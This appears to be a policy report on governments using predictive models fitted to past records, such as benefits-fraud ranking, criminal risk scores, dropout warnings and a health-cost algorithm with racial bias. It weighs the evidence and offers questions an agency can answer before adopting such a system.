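# Handing officials' decisions to predictive systems trained on past records

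## Officials, engineers and predictions: the background

Public bodies in many countries use statistical models, fitted to records of past cases, to decide or help decide whom to investigate, detain, pay or assist. A court may receive an estimate of the chance that a defendant will commit another offence before trial. A benefits office may rank claims by how likely each one is to contain an error. Without a model, these decisions fall to officials, such as judges, caseworkers and benefits examiners, who hold public authority to decide cases. The law usually gives them some discretion to judge each case individually.

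An examiner reading a claim wants to know what happened in that claim, while a predictive model applies a rule fitted to old claims and treats the new one as a member of the group that shares its recorded features. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of risk assessment in the criminal courts, express the difference as two formulas. The model's prediction is f(X), where X stands for recorded characteristics such as age, charges and criminal history. The judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U covers facts that the judge can see but the database lacks, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, and ε is noise, such as the judge's tiredness or a defendant's manner that reveals little about risk. Replacing g with f removes the noise, which is the usual argument for a model, but it also removes U, which is the usual argument against one. The formulas do not show which effect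 matters more, and the answer probably differs between bail hearings and benefit claims.

*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness and machine learning, rejects the frequent defence of models that human minds are black boxes too. Because minds are opaque, institutions rarely leave an important decision to one person. They use written rules, give several people set roles, require reasons and allow objections. On this view, a model takes over part of a bureaucracy and must meet the standards of a bureaucracy. That seems right for public decisions, though the same standards also count against real bureaucracies, which often fall short of them.

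### From records to consequences

The worked examples from here on use an invented benefits agency. It receives 100,000 claims a year and pays 2,000 of them wrongly, so the base rate of wrong payment (the share of all cases in which the outcome occurs) is 2%. It has staff to review 5,000 claims. If it chose those claims at random and every review caught any error, it would find about 100 wrong payments and miss about 1,900. The agency wants to choose claims in a way that finds more of the wrong payments.

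It starts with its past records, the stored claims and what became of them. Someone then has to name a target, the recorded outcome that the model will predict. The agency cares about wrong payment, but its files record only the overpayments that a reviewer detected. Nobody knows how the unreviewed claims would have turned out. Statisticians speak of selective labels where outcomes are known only for cases that earlier officials treated in a certain way. (A real agency would for the same reason have to estimate the figure of 2,000, which the invented one simply has.)

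In this report, engineers are the people who build, configure or maintain the system, whether the agency or a vendor employs them. They fit the model, meaning they try many versions of f on the past records and keep the one with the smallest prediction error. The fitted model gives every new claim a score, usually a probability or a rank. If the model is sound, a probability of 0.07 means that about seven in a hundred claims with those features turn out to be wrong.

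A score has no effect until the agency sets a cut-off, the score above which something happens. In the invented case, the agency can set the cut-off so that 5,000 claims lie above it, and each of those claims gets a flag. A flag on a claim that was in order all along is a wrong flag. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi ask whether a 20%, 35% or 45% chance of reoffending should count as high risk, and answer that the choice is normative and that data cannot settle it. The consequence of a flag is also a normative choice. It can be a telephone call, a request for payslips or a stopped payment, and fitting the model does not determine which.

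### Three kinds of automation

The textbook chapter classifies automated systems by what the computer takes over, and *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) sorts real systems in the same way. Public debate tends to group these systems together, even though they have little in common beyond using a computer.

Some software applies a rule that people have already written. Wang and colleagues give the example of Indiana's system for deciding who was eligible for welfare. Programmers coded the conditions by hand, and the program checked each applicant against them without learning from past cases. Other software imitates what officials or experts did before. For example, the model that grades essays in TOEFL, a test of English for foreign students, is trained to reproduce the marks that human graders gave. It becomes more consistent than the graders, but it keeps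 their prejudices and blind spots.

In the remaining kind, the computer looks for patterns that predict an outcome, and the decision is based on the prediction. The best-known case is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. It predicts an event in the world rather than a judge's earlier opinion. Wang and colleagues coined the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict individuals' future outcomes and make decisions about them based on those predictions. They consider such systems illegitimate until someone shows otherwise. Their definition excludes PredPol, which predicted crime by area to direct police patrols, because it made no decisions about individuals.

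The invented agency could code the legal income limit, fit one model to the claims that experienced examiners used to pull out for review, and fit another to the claims that proved wrong on review, all at the same time. The two models might share their software and nearly all their data, and differ only in the column that serves as the target. Yet the first would find claims that look suspicious to examiners, while the second would find claims that resemble past errors. Strictly, the second model predicts what a review would find, because a wrongly paid claim is already wrong when the model scores it. Wang and colleagues require a future outcome, but the textbook chapter's broader wording, an outcome or property of policy interest, fits benefits work better.

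Several of the best-known scandals did not involve prediction. Over some twenty years, British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud based on Horizon, a faulty accounting program. Australia's Robodebt scheme produced false debts by matching benefit records against tax records. *Designing transparency for government AI*, a post on the OECD's AI site, lists it among its warnings. The textbook chapter also describes a system for allotting state-paid home care that had a field for foot problems. An assessor entered that one person had none, because that person was an amputee. A model fitted to past records can fail in the same way, since it also uses only the fields somebody provided. But these cases are evidence about bad code, bad law and forms with no room for the unexpected, not about whether past records predict anything worth knowing. Britain's exam-grading algorithm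 of 2020 is more relevant, because it estimated the grades of pupils who had sat no exam.

### Who decides, and who only appears to

The use of a score is advisory if an official receives it and makes the decision, and determinative if the score settles the outcome without an official's judgement. American criminal courts use their tools in an advisory way. The judge still decides on bail or prison, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges often override the recommendation.

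One system can be both determinative and advisory. In the invented agency, the score alone determines which 5,000 claims go to review, so its use in that decision is determinative. An examiner then reads the file and decides whether the payment was right, with the score serving at most as advice. Whether the system as a whole counts as harmless therefore depends a good deal on how a review affects the claimant. If the agency suspends payment during the review, people lose money because of their scores before any official has looked at their claims.

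Delegation can be formal, as when a statute or an order hands a decision to a machine, but it can also happen without anyone ordering it. Suppose the invented agency's handbook says that an examiner decides every flagged claim, but the examiner has six minutes for each and must write a justification for clearing a claim but not for confirming the flag. After a year, nobody clears any, though the system is still officially advisory. Part of the cause may be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, and part is plainly the handbook. A high rate of agreement does not prove that officials have stopped deciding for themselves, since they ought to agree with a score that is right. Better evidence comes from cases in which the score was wrong and the file contained enough information to show that. Wang and colleagues accept that it is less clear whether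 a system belongs in their category when an official weighs its score among other factors, and they apply their criticism more strongly the closer a system comes to deciding by itself.

Legislators, ministers and heads of agencies set the policy: what the benefit is for, who may have it, and how much to spend on reviews. Engineers build the system, officials decide cases, and the person whose case it is supplies much of the data and bears the consequences. This division of labour is fairly clear when software applies a written rule, although the textbook chapter points out that programmers who receive a vague policy end up filling the gaps, and so make policy without the authority to do so. The division is less clear with prediction, because nobody writes the rule. Policy-setters state an aim, engineers translate it into a target and a set of features, and fitting the model to past records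 produces the rule. The official who has to defend the decision to a claimant may have taken no part in those steps.

### From parole tables to machine learning

The method is older than the computer. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, traces it to Ernest Burgess, a sociologist who worked with the Illinois Parole Board in the 1920s. Burgess wanted to know which facts about prisoners were associated with a return to crime. In 1928 he published a list of 21, including age, type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job. Each factor counted 0 or 1, and the score was the sum. Of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors, one committed another crime. Of the 25 men with fewer than five, 19 did. For the men in between, Burgess set a cut-off of ten. He hoped that the score would make parole fairer, less political and more generous, which contrasts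 with the reputation such tools later acquired.

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at Minnesota, gathered a dozen or so studies of this sort in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) and concluded that statistical rules seldom predicted worse than experts and often predicted better. He also distinguished mechanical rules from actuarial ones. A mechanical rule is any step-by-step procedure that turns data into a decision, and an actuarial rule is a mechanical rule based on how often things happened in the past. A tax credit with a fixed income threshold is mechanical but not actuarial, because automating it means coding an existing rule rather than predicting an outcome. Recht says that people called actuarial methods machine learning ten years ago and call them AI today.

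In the courts, at least, the name for these tools has changed faster than the tools themselves. LSI-R, a questionnaire for sentencing and probation that spread widely from the 1990s, grew out of clinical psychology and criminology. The Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use before trial, has nine factors. Its designers appear to have estimated the weights by logistic regression, a standard statistical technique, and rounded them to whole numbers so that staff could add them up, a method that resembles Burgess's. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi looked for advanced machine learning in working criminal risk assessment and could identify one instance, a Pennsylvania parole board system that uses random forests, a method that combines many decision trees. They consider COMPAS closer to an ordinary linear regression, whereas Wang and colleagues classify it as machine learning. The label matters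 little here, because past cases guided the choice of factors or weights in all of these tools, and the simple ones raise questions about targets, cut-offs and wrong flags as much as the complex ones do.

### How many systems are in use

Nobody has a reliable count of these systems, but several governments now publish registers, and the totals are large and rising. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,450 descriptions from 513 affiliated organisations on 5 June 2026, up from 1,034 in July 2025. In the United States, GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 3,611 uses of AI across 56 federal agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier. The British register held 59 records in May 2025 (Data in Government, *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government*, 2025), and the post on the OECD's site put it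 at 125 in 2026. Canada opened a register in November 2025 (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025), and CDO Magazine counted more than 400 entries, some of them still early research.

These counts cover more than predictions about people. Recent entries in the Dutch Algorithm Register include a model of bicycle traffic, a hand-written decision tree that helps inspectors prioritise new healthcare providers, and a municipality's trial of Microsoft Copilot, which the register classes as "impactful". The first fifty entries on the British register, *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*, include many chatbots, drafting aids and calculators. Going by their one-line descriptions, only two of the fifty clearly score an individual's risk. One estimates the risk of reoffending among people under probation supervision,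 and the other assesses the risk of fraud in requests for advances of Universal Credit, the main British working-age benefit. A tool that helps caseworkers prevent breakdowns in child maintenance payments may be a third.

Official categories narrow the field but don't separate predictive systems from others. The Dutch dashboard lists 41 high-risk systems, 653 impactful algorithms and 757 others. American agencies marked 445 uses as high-impact in their inventory, according to *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent copy of the data. But agencies label their own uses, and the label brings duties. FedScoop reported that some agencies removed the label around the date those duties fell due.

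The registers also miss systems. In December 2024, Open State Foundation's *Algoritmetransparantie 5 sterrenmodel samenvatting* (2024) estimated that the Dutch register covered 2% of the government's impactful algorithms after two years. The foundation is a campaign group, and its figure relies on an estimated total. The register has grown since, but several hundred affiliated or eligible bodies still list nothing. Wang and colleagues looked specifically for predictive systems in 387 articles, reports and other documents. *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, their summary for a general audience, reports that they found 47 real applications, used by banks and employers as well as governments. That number is a minimum, because the search could not find systems that nobody had written about.

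## Should the decision rest on a prediction?

The invented benefits agency could allocate its 5,000 reviews without a model. It could publish a rule, such as reviewing every self-employed claimant, or let experienced examiners choose the claims that look odd to them. It could also reduce the need for reviews by having employers send wage figures straight to the agency, which might prevent many wrong payments. Prediction is an alternative to each of these approaches, but the agency can also combine it with any of them.

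Johnson and Zhang, who study how governments ration help, use the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an organisation would do without a model. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, treat this counterfactual as part of the designer's problem. For American housing vouchers it is a list of priority categories, and for bail it is the judge's discretion. A model that looks bad compared with an ideal decision can still look good compared with the real alternative, so anyone who argues for or against prediction needs to name that alternative.

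### Where a forecast is enough

In 2015 Jon Kleinberg and three colleagues coined the term "prediction policy problems" for policy choices that require a good forecast but no knowledge of causes. Laufer (2019), in *Compounding Injustice*, an undergraduate thesis on criminal risk scores, recounts their example. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella to work needs to know whether it will rain but not why, because the umbrella has no effect on the causes of rain. Kleinberg and colleagues thought that quantitative policy research had focused too much on cause and effect, and that many decisions in medicine, education, lending and bail could benefit from forecasts alone.

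A little notation shows when this works. Let a be the action, Y the outcome, and V(a, Y) the value of the result. A small change in the action changes the value by

∂V/∂a + (∂V/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂a).

Here ∂V/∂a is the value of the action with the outcome held fixed. An umbrella, for example, is useful in rain and a nuisance in sunshine. The product after the plus sign is the value the action has through changing the outcome. Carrying an umbrella doesn't change the weather, so ∂Y/∂a is zero and so is the product. The only remaining unknown is Y, which can be estimated with a forecast.

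The invented agency's reviews come close to this. A review cannot change whether last month's claim was correct, and it is worth the staff time mainly if the claim was wrong, so a ranking by probability of error is most of what the agency needs. But many public decisions about individuals are meant to change what happens next, as when schools offer tutoring or courts attach conditions to bail.

Kleinberg and colleagues' main case was hip and knee replacement for patients on Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. They predicted which patients would die between one and twelve months after the operation, too soon to gain much from it. By their figures, giving the riskiest 10% of operations to lower-risk patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year but make 38,533 people who would have survived wait. Wang and colleagues object that nearly four people would wait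 for every futile operation avoided, and that survival is a poor measure of benefit because patients recover at different speeds and value the operation differently. This ratio leaves out the patients who would receive the operations instead. Still, a forecast of death that is wrong about four times in five probably does not justify moving a particular person down the list against her wishes.

### Crude rules and untested ones

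Johnson and Zhang argue for prediction by closely examining published rules. As Wang and colleagues summarise it, policy-makers begin with a vague agreement that help should go to the deserving. They pick attributes that seem relevant, such as income and number of children, divide them into categories ("in poverty" or not), and join the categories with "and" and "or". Nobody states the goal precisely, so nobody can check whether the rule serves it, and an organised group such as veterans can get its own category added. The rules are also crude, because a family one dollar above the income line gets the same treatment as a rich one. Johnson and Zhang found that the priority categories for housing vouchers mixed several aims, including old ideas of who deserves help, ties to the local area, and health.

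In principle, models do better on both counts, because engineers have to state what the model should predict and can count how often it is wrong. A model is also cheaper and more consistent than officials.

Wang and colleagues answer that a well-designed scoring formula, simple enough to work out by hand, often predicts about as well as machine learning, and that nothing stops an agency from testing its rules. The second point seems to me true but limited, because agencies have always been free to test their rules and seldom have. Still, it means that an agency should compare a model with a tested simple rule as well as with random choice. Suppose the invented agency tries a simple rule on its past records and 8% of the claims it selects prove wrong, against 10% for the model. (This ignores the problem of selective labels.) With 5,000 reviews a year, random choice would find 100 wrong payments,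 the rule 400 and the model 500. The model would then find 100 more wrong payments a year than the rule, but a vendor who compares it with random choice will claim 400 more.

### The case against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues, who put the burden of justifying predictive optimization on the developer or the body that uses it, base their argument on eight cases. They found 47 applications in 387 documents, which they drew from news searches for the word "algorithm", papers at a large machine-learning conference, contests and datasets on the data-science site Kaggle, and a few reports by industry and non-profit groups. They chose eight applications that had severe consequences, were widely used, were still running and were documented well enough to criticise. Two of these are COMPAS and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which an American county uses in deciding which families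 to investigate for child maltreatment. The others deal with hiring, students at risk of dropping out, loans, suicide risk, medical care and life insurance.

They raise seven objections to these: a good prediction may not lead to a good decision, the target is often a poor proxy for what matters, the records may not match the people or times the model is applied to, social outcomes are hard to predict, errors fall unequally on different groups, proper ways to contest decisions use up the savings, and people change their behaviour to get a better score. They report at least some evidence for every objection in every case, 56 combinations in all.

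The evidence in that table is weaker than it looks. For 34 of the 56 combinations it is partial or circumstantial, which can mean that a similar system elsewhere had the fault. All seven ratings for Velogica, a tool for life insurers, rest on such evidence. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the gap in the evidence to developers' secrecy. They may be right, but secrecy does not show that the fault exists. The table also covers only eight prominent systems, which is a weak basis for expecting the same failures in a small, routine tool that no journalist has covered.

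But the argument about who must prove what does not depend on the table. The agency has the records, the staff and the power to test its system, and the people it affects usually have none of these. Wang and colleagues also demand more justification when the consequences are more severe, when the decision-maker is a government body, when people cannot avoid the decision-maker, and when the decision imposes a burden such as detention rather than offering an opportunity such as a university place. A benefits agency that predicts who is claiming wrongly has much more to justify than a travel company that predicts who wants a holiday, because benefit claimants have nowhere else to go.

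### Knowing the risk without knowing the remedy

Suppose the invented agency also has money for advisers who phone claimants and help them report their income. One claimant has a 40% chance of making an error because her employer sends payslips late, and a call would lower it to 38%. Another has a 20% chance because he misreads the form, and a call would lower it to 5%. A model that predicts errors would rank her above him for a call, although a call would help him far more.

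Y(0) is the outcome without the call, with 1 meaning an error, and Y(1) is the outcome with it. The model estimates the risk, E[Y(0) | X], which is the expected outcome without a call for people with recorded features X. To choose well whom to call, the agency needs the effect, E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X], which is how much a call reduces the expected error. Records from before the calls began contain no Y(1), so engineers cannot learn the effect from them, however many claims they include. The usual remedy is to run an experiment.

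Risk scores can also draw attention away from cheaper actions. Courts use them to identify defendants who may miss a hearing, and then set bail or detain them. Yet Wang and colleagues cite research in which reminders of the court date reduced missed hearings. The court's action can also cause the outcome that the model predicts. Wang and colleagues point to evidence that higher bail raises the chance of reoffending. Laufer found signs of a similar effect in Philadelphia court records, where imprisonment was associated with more convictions later, even after he accounted for known risk factors. Such records cannot rule out that judges had imprisoned people who were already more likely to reoffend.

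The most informative test of the gap between predicting who is at risk and knowing how to help them comes from Wisconsin. Since 2012 the state's education department has used a Dropout Early Warning System, which estimates each pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. It covers grades 5 to 8, roughly ages 10 to 14, and uses more than 40 features, including test scores, family income and school size. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, followed about 215,000 eighth-graders to see who graduated.

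The scores predicted well. Nearly 97% of the pupils labelled low risk graduated on time, against 83% of those labelled moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those labelled high risk. The AUC was 0.80, which means that about 80% of the time, the system gives a randomly chosen pupil who graduated on time a better score than a randomly chosen pupil who did not.

To find out whether the labels helped anyone, Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off, who are almost alike. The system adds a margin of about 0.03 to each pupil's estimated chance of graduating and compares the sum with a cut-off of 0.785. Pupils just below the cut-off get the high-risk label, and those just above it get the moderate one. Within 0.01 of the cut-off, chance largely decides who falls on which side. A jump in the graduation rate there would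 therefore probably be caused by the label and whatever the school did because of it.

| Change of label | Estimated change in on-time graduation | 95% confidence interval | Pupils near the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |

These results are consistent with both a useful effect and no effect. The study does not rule out a rise of nearly five points, which would be large for a system that mostly puts a label on a web page. It also compares only pupils near the cutoff, so it does not measure the effect on those with the lowest scores. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may have lacked the guidance and money to act on a high-risk label. If so, the problem was the help available, which a more accurate score would not have changed.

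Perdomo and colleagues then ask whether the state needed scores for individual pupils at all. In Wisconsin, where schools are highly segregated by income and race, a pupil's school and district already provide most of the information about who will drop out. Five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. Adding pupils' own test scores and absences improves the prediction only slightly, and the researchers argue that targeting help by school would raise graduation at least as much as targeting it by individual score. Perdomo told The Markup (2023), a news site that investigates technology, that this would also be much easier to act on. Their argument assumes that help works equally well for any pupil who is not already very likely to graduate. If tutoring works much better for some pupils than for others, individual information could matter again, though not necessarily in the form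 of a dropout score. The researchers also warn against applying the result to places as different as New York City.

Other trials had mixed results. Perdomo and colleagues describe a federal experiment with 73 schools and about 38,000 students, in which warning systems slightly reduced chronic absence after a year but had no visible effect on suspensions or low grades. Liu and colleagues report that advising guided by student data raised graduation by seven percentage points in a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University. The university tested the data and the advising together, so the trial doesn't show how much the predictions contributed. Liu and colleagues also mention a trial in which caseworkers for the unemployed received advice on which programme would help each person most. The tool estimated effects rather than risks, as recommended above, but the caseworkers largely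 ignored its advice.

### How far anyone can predict a life

Wisconsin's dropouts were fairly predictable, but many outcomes that matter to public bodies are not. The best-known evidence is the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, a contest that used a long-running survey of American children born around 2000, many of them to unmarried mothers. Researchers received data on more than 4,200 families from the child's birth to age nine, and tried to predict six outcomes at age fifteen. The organisers scored the entries by R², the fraction by which a model reduces squared error compared with guessing the average for everybody. A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than guessing the average scores 0. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that the best scores among 160 entries were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for a lay-off. A regression with four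 variables chosen by an expert did almost as well.

Six outcomes is a small sample, and the organisers may have picked hard ones. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same survey to try to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. The most predictable outcomes mostly change slowly or follow from biology, such as whether the parents were married to each other (R² of 0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53).

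Cantrell and colleagues also measured "skill", the gain in R² over a model with a single feature. The median gain was 0.01 overall and only 0.06 among the most predictable tenth of outcomes. The complex models gained so little partly because one earlier fact, such as last year's income, often provides most of the information useful for prediction.

It is unclear how much of this applies to a working agency. The predictions from the survey are for six years ahead, while many agencies predict only weeks or months ahead, which is probably easier. Agencies usually have records on far more people, but less information about each person. In one respect the test was easier than real use, because all the children came from one cohort, while a deployed model has to work in later years. So far Cantrell and colleagues have analysed half the sample (2,121 families) and kept the rest for a final check.

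They used standard methods, and newer ones might do better. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) adapted a language model with 24 billion parameters to life histories from about 65,000 people in a German household survey. Given a life up to some point, the model predicted the next type of event correctly 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees. When the prediction also had to include the person's age at the event, the language model was right 35.3% of the time and XGBoost 15.0%. That is a little more than double, although the paper's summary gives a threefold improvement. Some of these events are also easy to predict, since the end of military service, for example, nearly always comes after its start. The gain in timing is real, but it doesn't yet show that anyone can foresee an eviction or a job loss, so it is worth testing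 the method on outcomes that agencies care about.

More data have not removed the limit either, as *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (2026) shows. Cantrell and colleagues report that in that work a small survey predicted births better than the records of a whole population, largely because the survey had asked people whether they intended to have children. An agency's files may likewise lack the most useful information, even if it holds millions of them.

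A model with a low R² can still be useful for rationing, which critics of prediction tend to overlook. The invented agency's model flags 5,000 claims, of which 10% are wrong. If it treats all flagged claims alike and all unflagged claims alike, its R² is only about 0.017, yet it finds five times as many wrong payments as random choice. The simple rule that finds 400 has an R² of about 0.01. This difference in R² is smaller than the median gain that Cantrell and colleagues call very small, but it means the model finds 100 more wrong payments a year. However, 4,500 of the 5,000 flagged claims were in order, so a flag would be a terrible reason to stop somebody's payment, even if it can be a sensible way to choose which files to open.

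### Judging people by what others did

The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) quotes Kennise Perry, who went to school in Milwaukee and thinks her schools probably saw her as high risk. She said the system gives such children no chance: "you're already labeling them." More accurate predictions would not resolve her objection. Even if exactly 70 of every 100 pupils with her score graduate, she can reply that the other 99 are different people and that a school should respond to what she does.

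The objection has more force where the state punishes or confines. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) describes pretrial detention based on risk as a form of "precrime", because it confines people to prevent crimes they have not committed. Critics of such detention say that the state stops treating these people as responsible agents, who might yet choose to obey the law. Narayanan wants this debate to happen but does not take a side in it. Laufer traces the same idea in sentencing to "selective incapacitation", a 1982 proposal to identify the offenders who posed the greatest future risk and confine them. He also notes that a Californian risk score from the 1970s used race as one of only four factors. Race was correlated with reoffending in the records, so someone who cares only about accuracy has no reason to leave it out.

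Defenders of prediction reply that officials generalise too. A judge who releases a defendant because he shows remorse is relying on a belief about remorseful people, formed from other cases and probably never checked. Published rules generalise even more crudely. A minimum driving age bars every younger teenager from driving, including the careful ones. Wang and colleagues imagine a state that replaces its age limit with a model of accident risk that relies on the applicant's neighbourhood and wealth. The model uses more facts about each applicant than the age limit does, but most people would probably think it less fair.

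The reply succeeds against anyone who demands decisions free of generalisation, since every institution generalises when it makes decisions. But it does not show that all generalisations are equally acceptable. An age limit applies to everyone alike, lets families plan ahead, and is one that everyone eventually passes. A judge, if she listens, can consider a fact that the database has no field for.

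The person's ability to answer the generalisation with facts seems to matter most. If the invented agency opens a claimant's file because of other people's errors, she can produce her payslips, and the review then depends on her own case. A detained defendant cannot show that he would have stayed out of trouble, because detention removes his only chance to prove it. An offer of help needs less justification than either, since a person can deserve tutoring without having done anything wrong, but Perry's complaint was about a system meant to help.

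### The bureaucracy around the model

Much of the public argument about these systems has been about statistical fairness, above all whether one racial group is wrongly flagged more often than another. Narayanan thinks this is the wrong place to start. He asks whether it would be just to detain people based on COMPAS scores if the journalists who found a racial disparity in them had found none. The objections about precrime and about defendants' inability to challenge a score would be unaffected.

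Narayanan's stronger example comes from hiring. Vendors of automated interviews advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but he knows of no vendor that has let outsiders check whether its product predicts job performance. A German broadcaster found that one video tool gave an applicant a higher score when a bookshelf appeared behind them. Such a tool could score every group equally and still be worthless. Narayanan calls fairness work on these products a bandage for a bandage, because the products cover up a hiring process that employers don't know how to fix. He wants researchers to ask how to design "algorithmic bureaucracies", meaning the whole system of rules, staff, model and appeals.

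He gives the fairness movement credit for some repairs, such as Amazon's decision to scrap a biased tool for screening job applications. And he admits that nobody has good evidence on whether small improvements delay larger reforms. His argument shows that equal error rates are not enough. It gives no reason to stop measuring them, and he and his co-authors elsewhere recommend them as a diagnostic. (He is also an author of *Against Predictive Optimization* and of the paper by Liu and colleagues, so the agreement among these works is less independent than the number of titles suggests.)

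We can see the alternatives to prediction again when we look at the whole bureaucracy. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, American authorities used published categories, though they could have ranked people by predicted risk of death. Predictions still informed the categories, since the order by age reflected the risk of dying, but health workers came early partly in recognition of the danger they had accepted. People could understand the order, argue about it and estimate when their turn would come. Wang and colleagues take this as a model for other decisions, in which officials would use statistics to draw up categories that the public could see and dispute. Interest groups can dispute them too, which was Johnson and Zhang's complaint.

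Where nobody can predict merit or success well, Wang and colleagues suggest a partial lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. It would suit research grants better than bail. The invented agency could use a lottery to choose some of the claims it reviews, and would learn about errors that both its examiners and its model miss.

An agency can also spend the money on reducing the shortage. Liu and colleagues advise weighing the full cost of a predictive system, including its upkeep, against other uses of the money. If getting wage figures directly from employers would prevent 800 of the invented agency's 2,000 wrong payments, it would do more than the model, which finds 500, and it would not require anyone to repay money or go through a review. But that sort of change may need a new law, whereas an agency can usually buy a model out of its own budget, which probably explains some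 of the model's appeal.

### Questions to answer before building anything

Wang and colleagues have published a rubric of 27 questions for people who want to build a predictive system or to resist one. An agency can settle much with fewer questions, and should do so before it hires engineers or signs a contract.

1. What does the present method achieve? An agency that cannot say how many wrong payments its examiners find now will not be able to tell whether a model finds more.
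2. How well would the best simple rule do on the same cases? The agency should fix in advance the smallest gain over that rule that would pay for a model and its upkeep.
3. Will the action change the outcome that the model predicts? If it will, the agency needs evidence about whom the action helps, preferably from a trial, and a risk score cannot supply it.
4. Is there money and staff for what follows a high score? If a school has no tutor to offer, it gains little from a list of pupils who need one.
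5. Does the decision have to be about individuals? Errors may cluster in one local office, one employer or one badly worded question on the form, and the agency can fix the question without scoring anybody.
6. What could a person with a high score show to prove the prediction wrong in her case? If the honest answer is nothing, the agency should not use the score to impose a burden on her.
7. Could the agency prevent the problem, or end the shortage, for the same money?
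8. Which result would make the agency give up the plan? It should write the answer down while it is still willing to give one.

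## Choosing what to predict from past records

Suppose the invented agency has answered these questions and decides to build a model. Its engineers now need to choose a column in the files as the target. They could predict whether a review finds any overpayment, how much money it finds, or whether the claimant misled the agency on purpose. Say one claimant has a 40% chance of a €50 overpayment and another has a 10% chance of a €3,000 one. A model that predicts whether there is an overpayment ranks the first claimant higher, while a model that predicts the amount ranks the second higher, because the expected overpayments are €20 and €300. Both rankings are correct, and the choice between them depends on whether the agency wants to find more errors or more money. None of these targets would identify people whom the agency underpays.

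The choice of target is therefore a policy choice, even when an engineer simply picks the column with the fewest missing entries. The records also limit the choice, because they contain only what someone noticed and wrote down. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi define the task of criminal risk tools as predicting rearrest, failure to appear in court or a new conviction. None of these is the same as committing a crime, since a thief who is never caught counts as a success and an innocent man who is arrested counts as a failure. If police patrol one neighbourhood twice as heavily as another, its residents will probably be arrested more often for the same conduct, and more records of the same kind will not distinguish differences in conduct from differences in patrolling.

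### Health spending as a stand-in for need

The best-documented case of a badly chosen target comes from American health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial tool that hospitals used to pick patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Tools of this type score about 200 million people a year, according to industry estimates. The researchers had the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for the extra care, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

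The tool did not use race. It predicted patients' medical costs for the following year about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients' costs were $5,147 and White patients' were $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The health system spent $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including discrimination, mistrust of doctors, and problems with transport, jobs and child care that keep poor patients from seeing a doctor. A model that predicts spending accurately will therefore underestimate the needs of people on whom too little is spent.

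To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a ranking in which sicker Black patients just below the cutoff replaced healthier White patients just above it, until the Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally ill. The Black share of the top 3% rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation relied on the illnesses patients turned out to have, which are not available when a model makes its predictions. The researchers also trained three models on the same inputs, changing only what each was trained to predict, and this experiment is a better guide to what a hospital could achieve.

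| Target | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, so a hospital that ran the programme purely to save money could defend the original target. Obermeyer and colleagues answer that such programmes don't reduce costs overall and work mainly by preventing emergencies. Doctors' discretion had corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

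The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Changing the target to a combination of health and cost reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score by 84%. But a condition enters the file only after a doctor diagnoses it, so if Black patients see doctors less, the count of conditions understates their need too, and the true gap was probably larger. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker at a given score.

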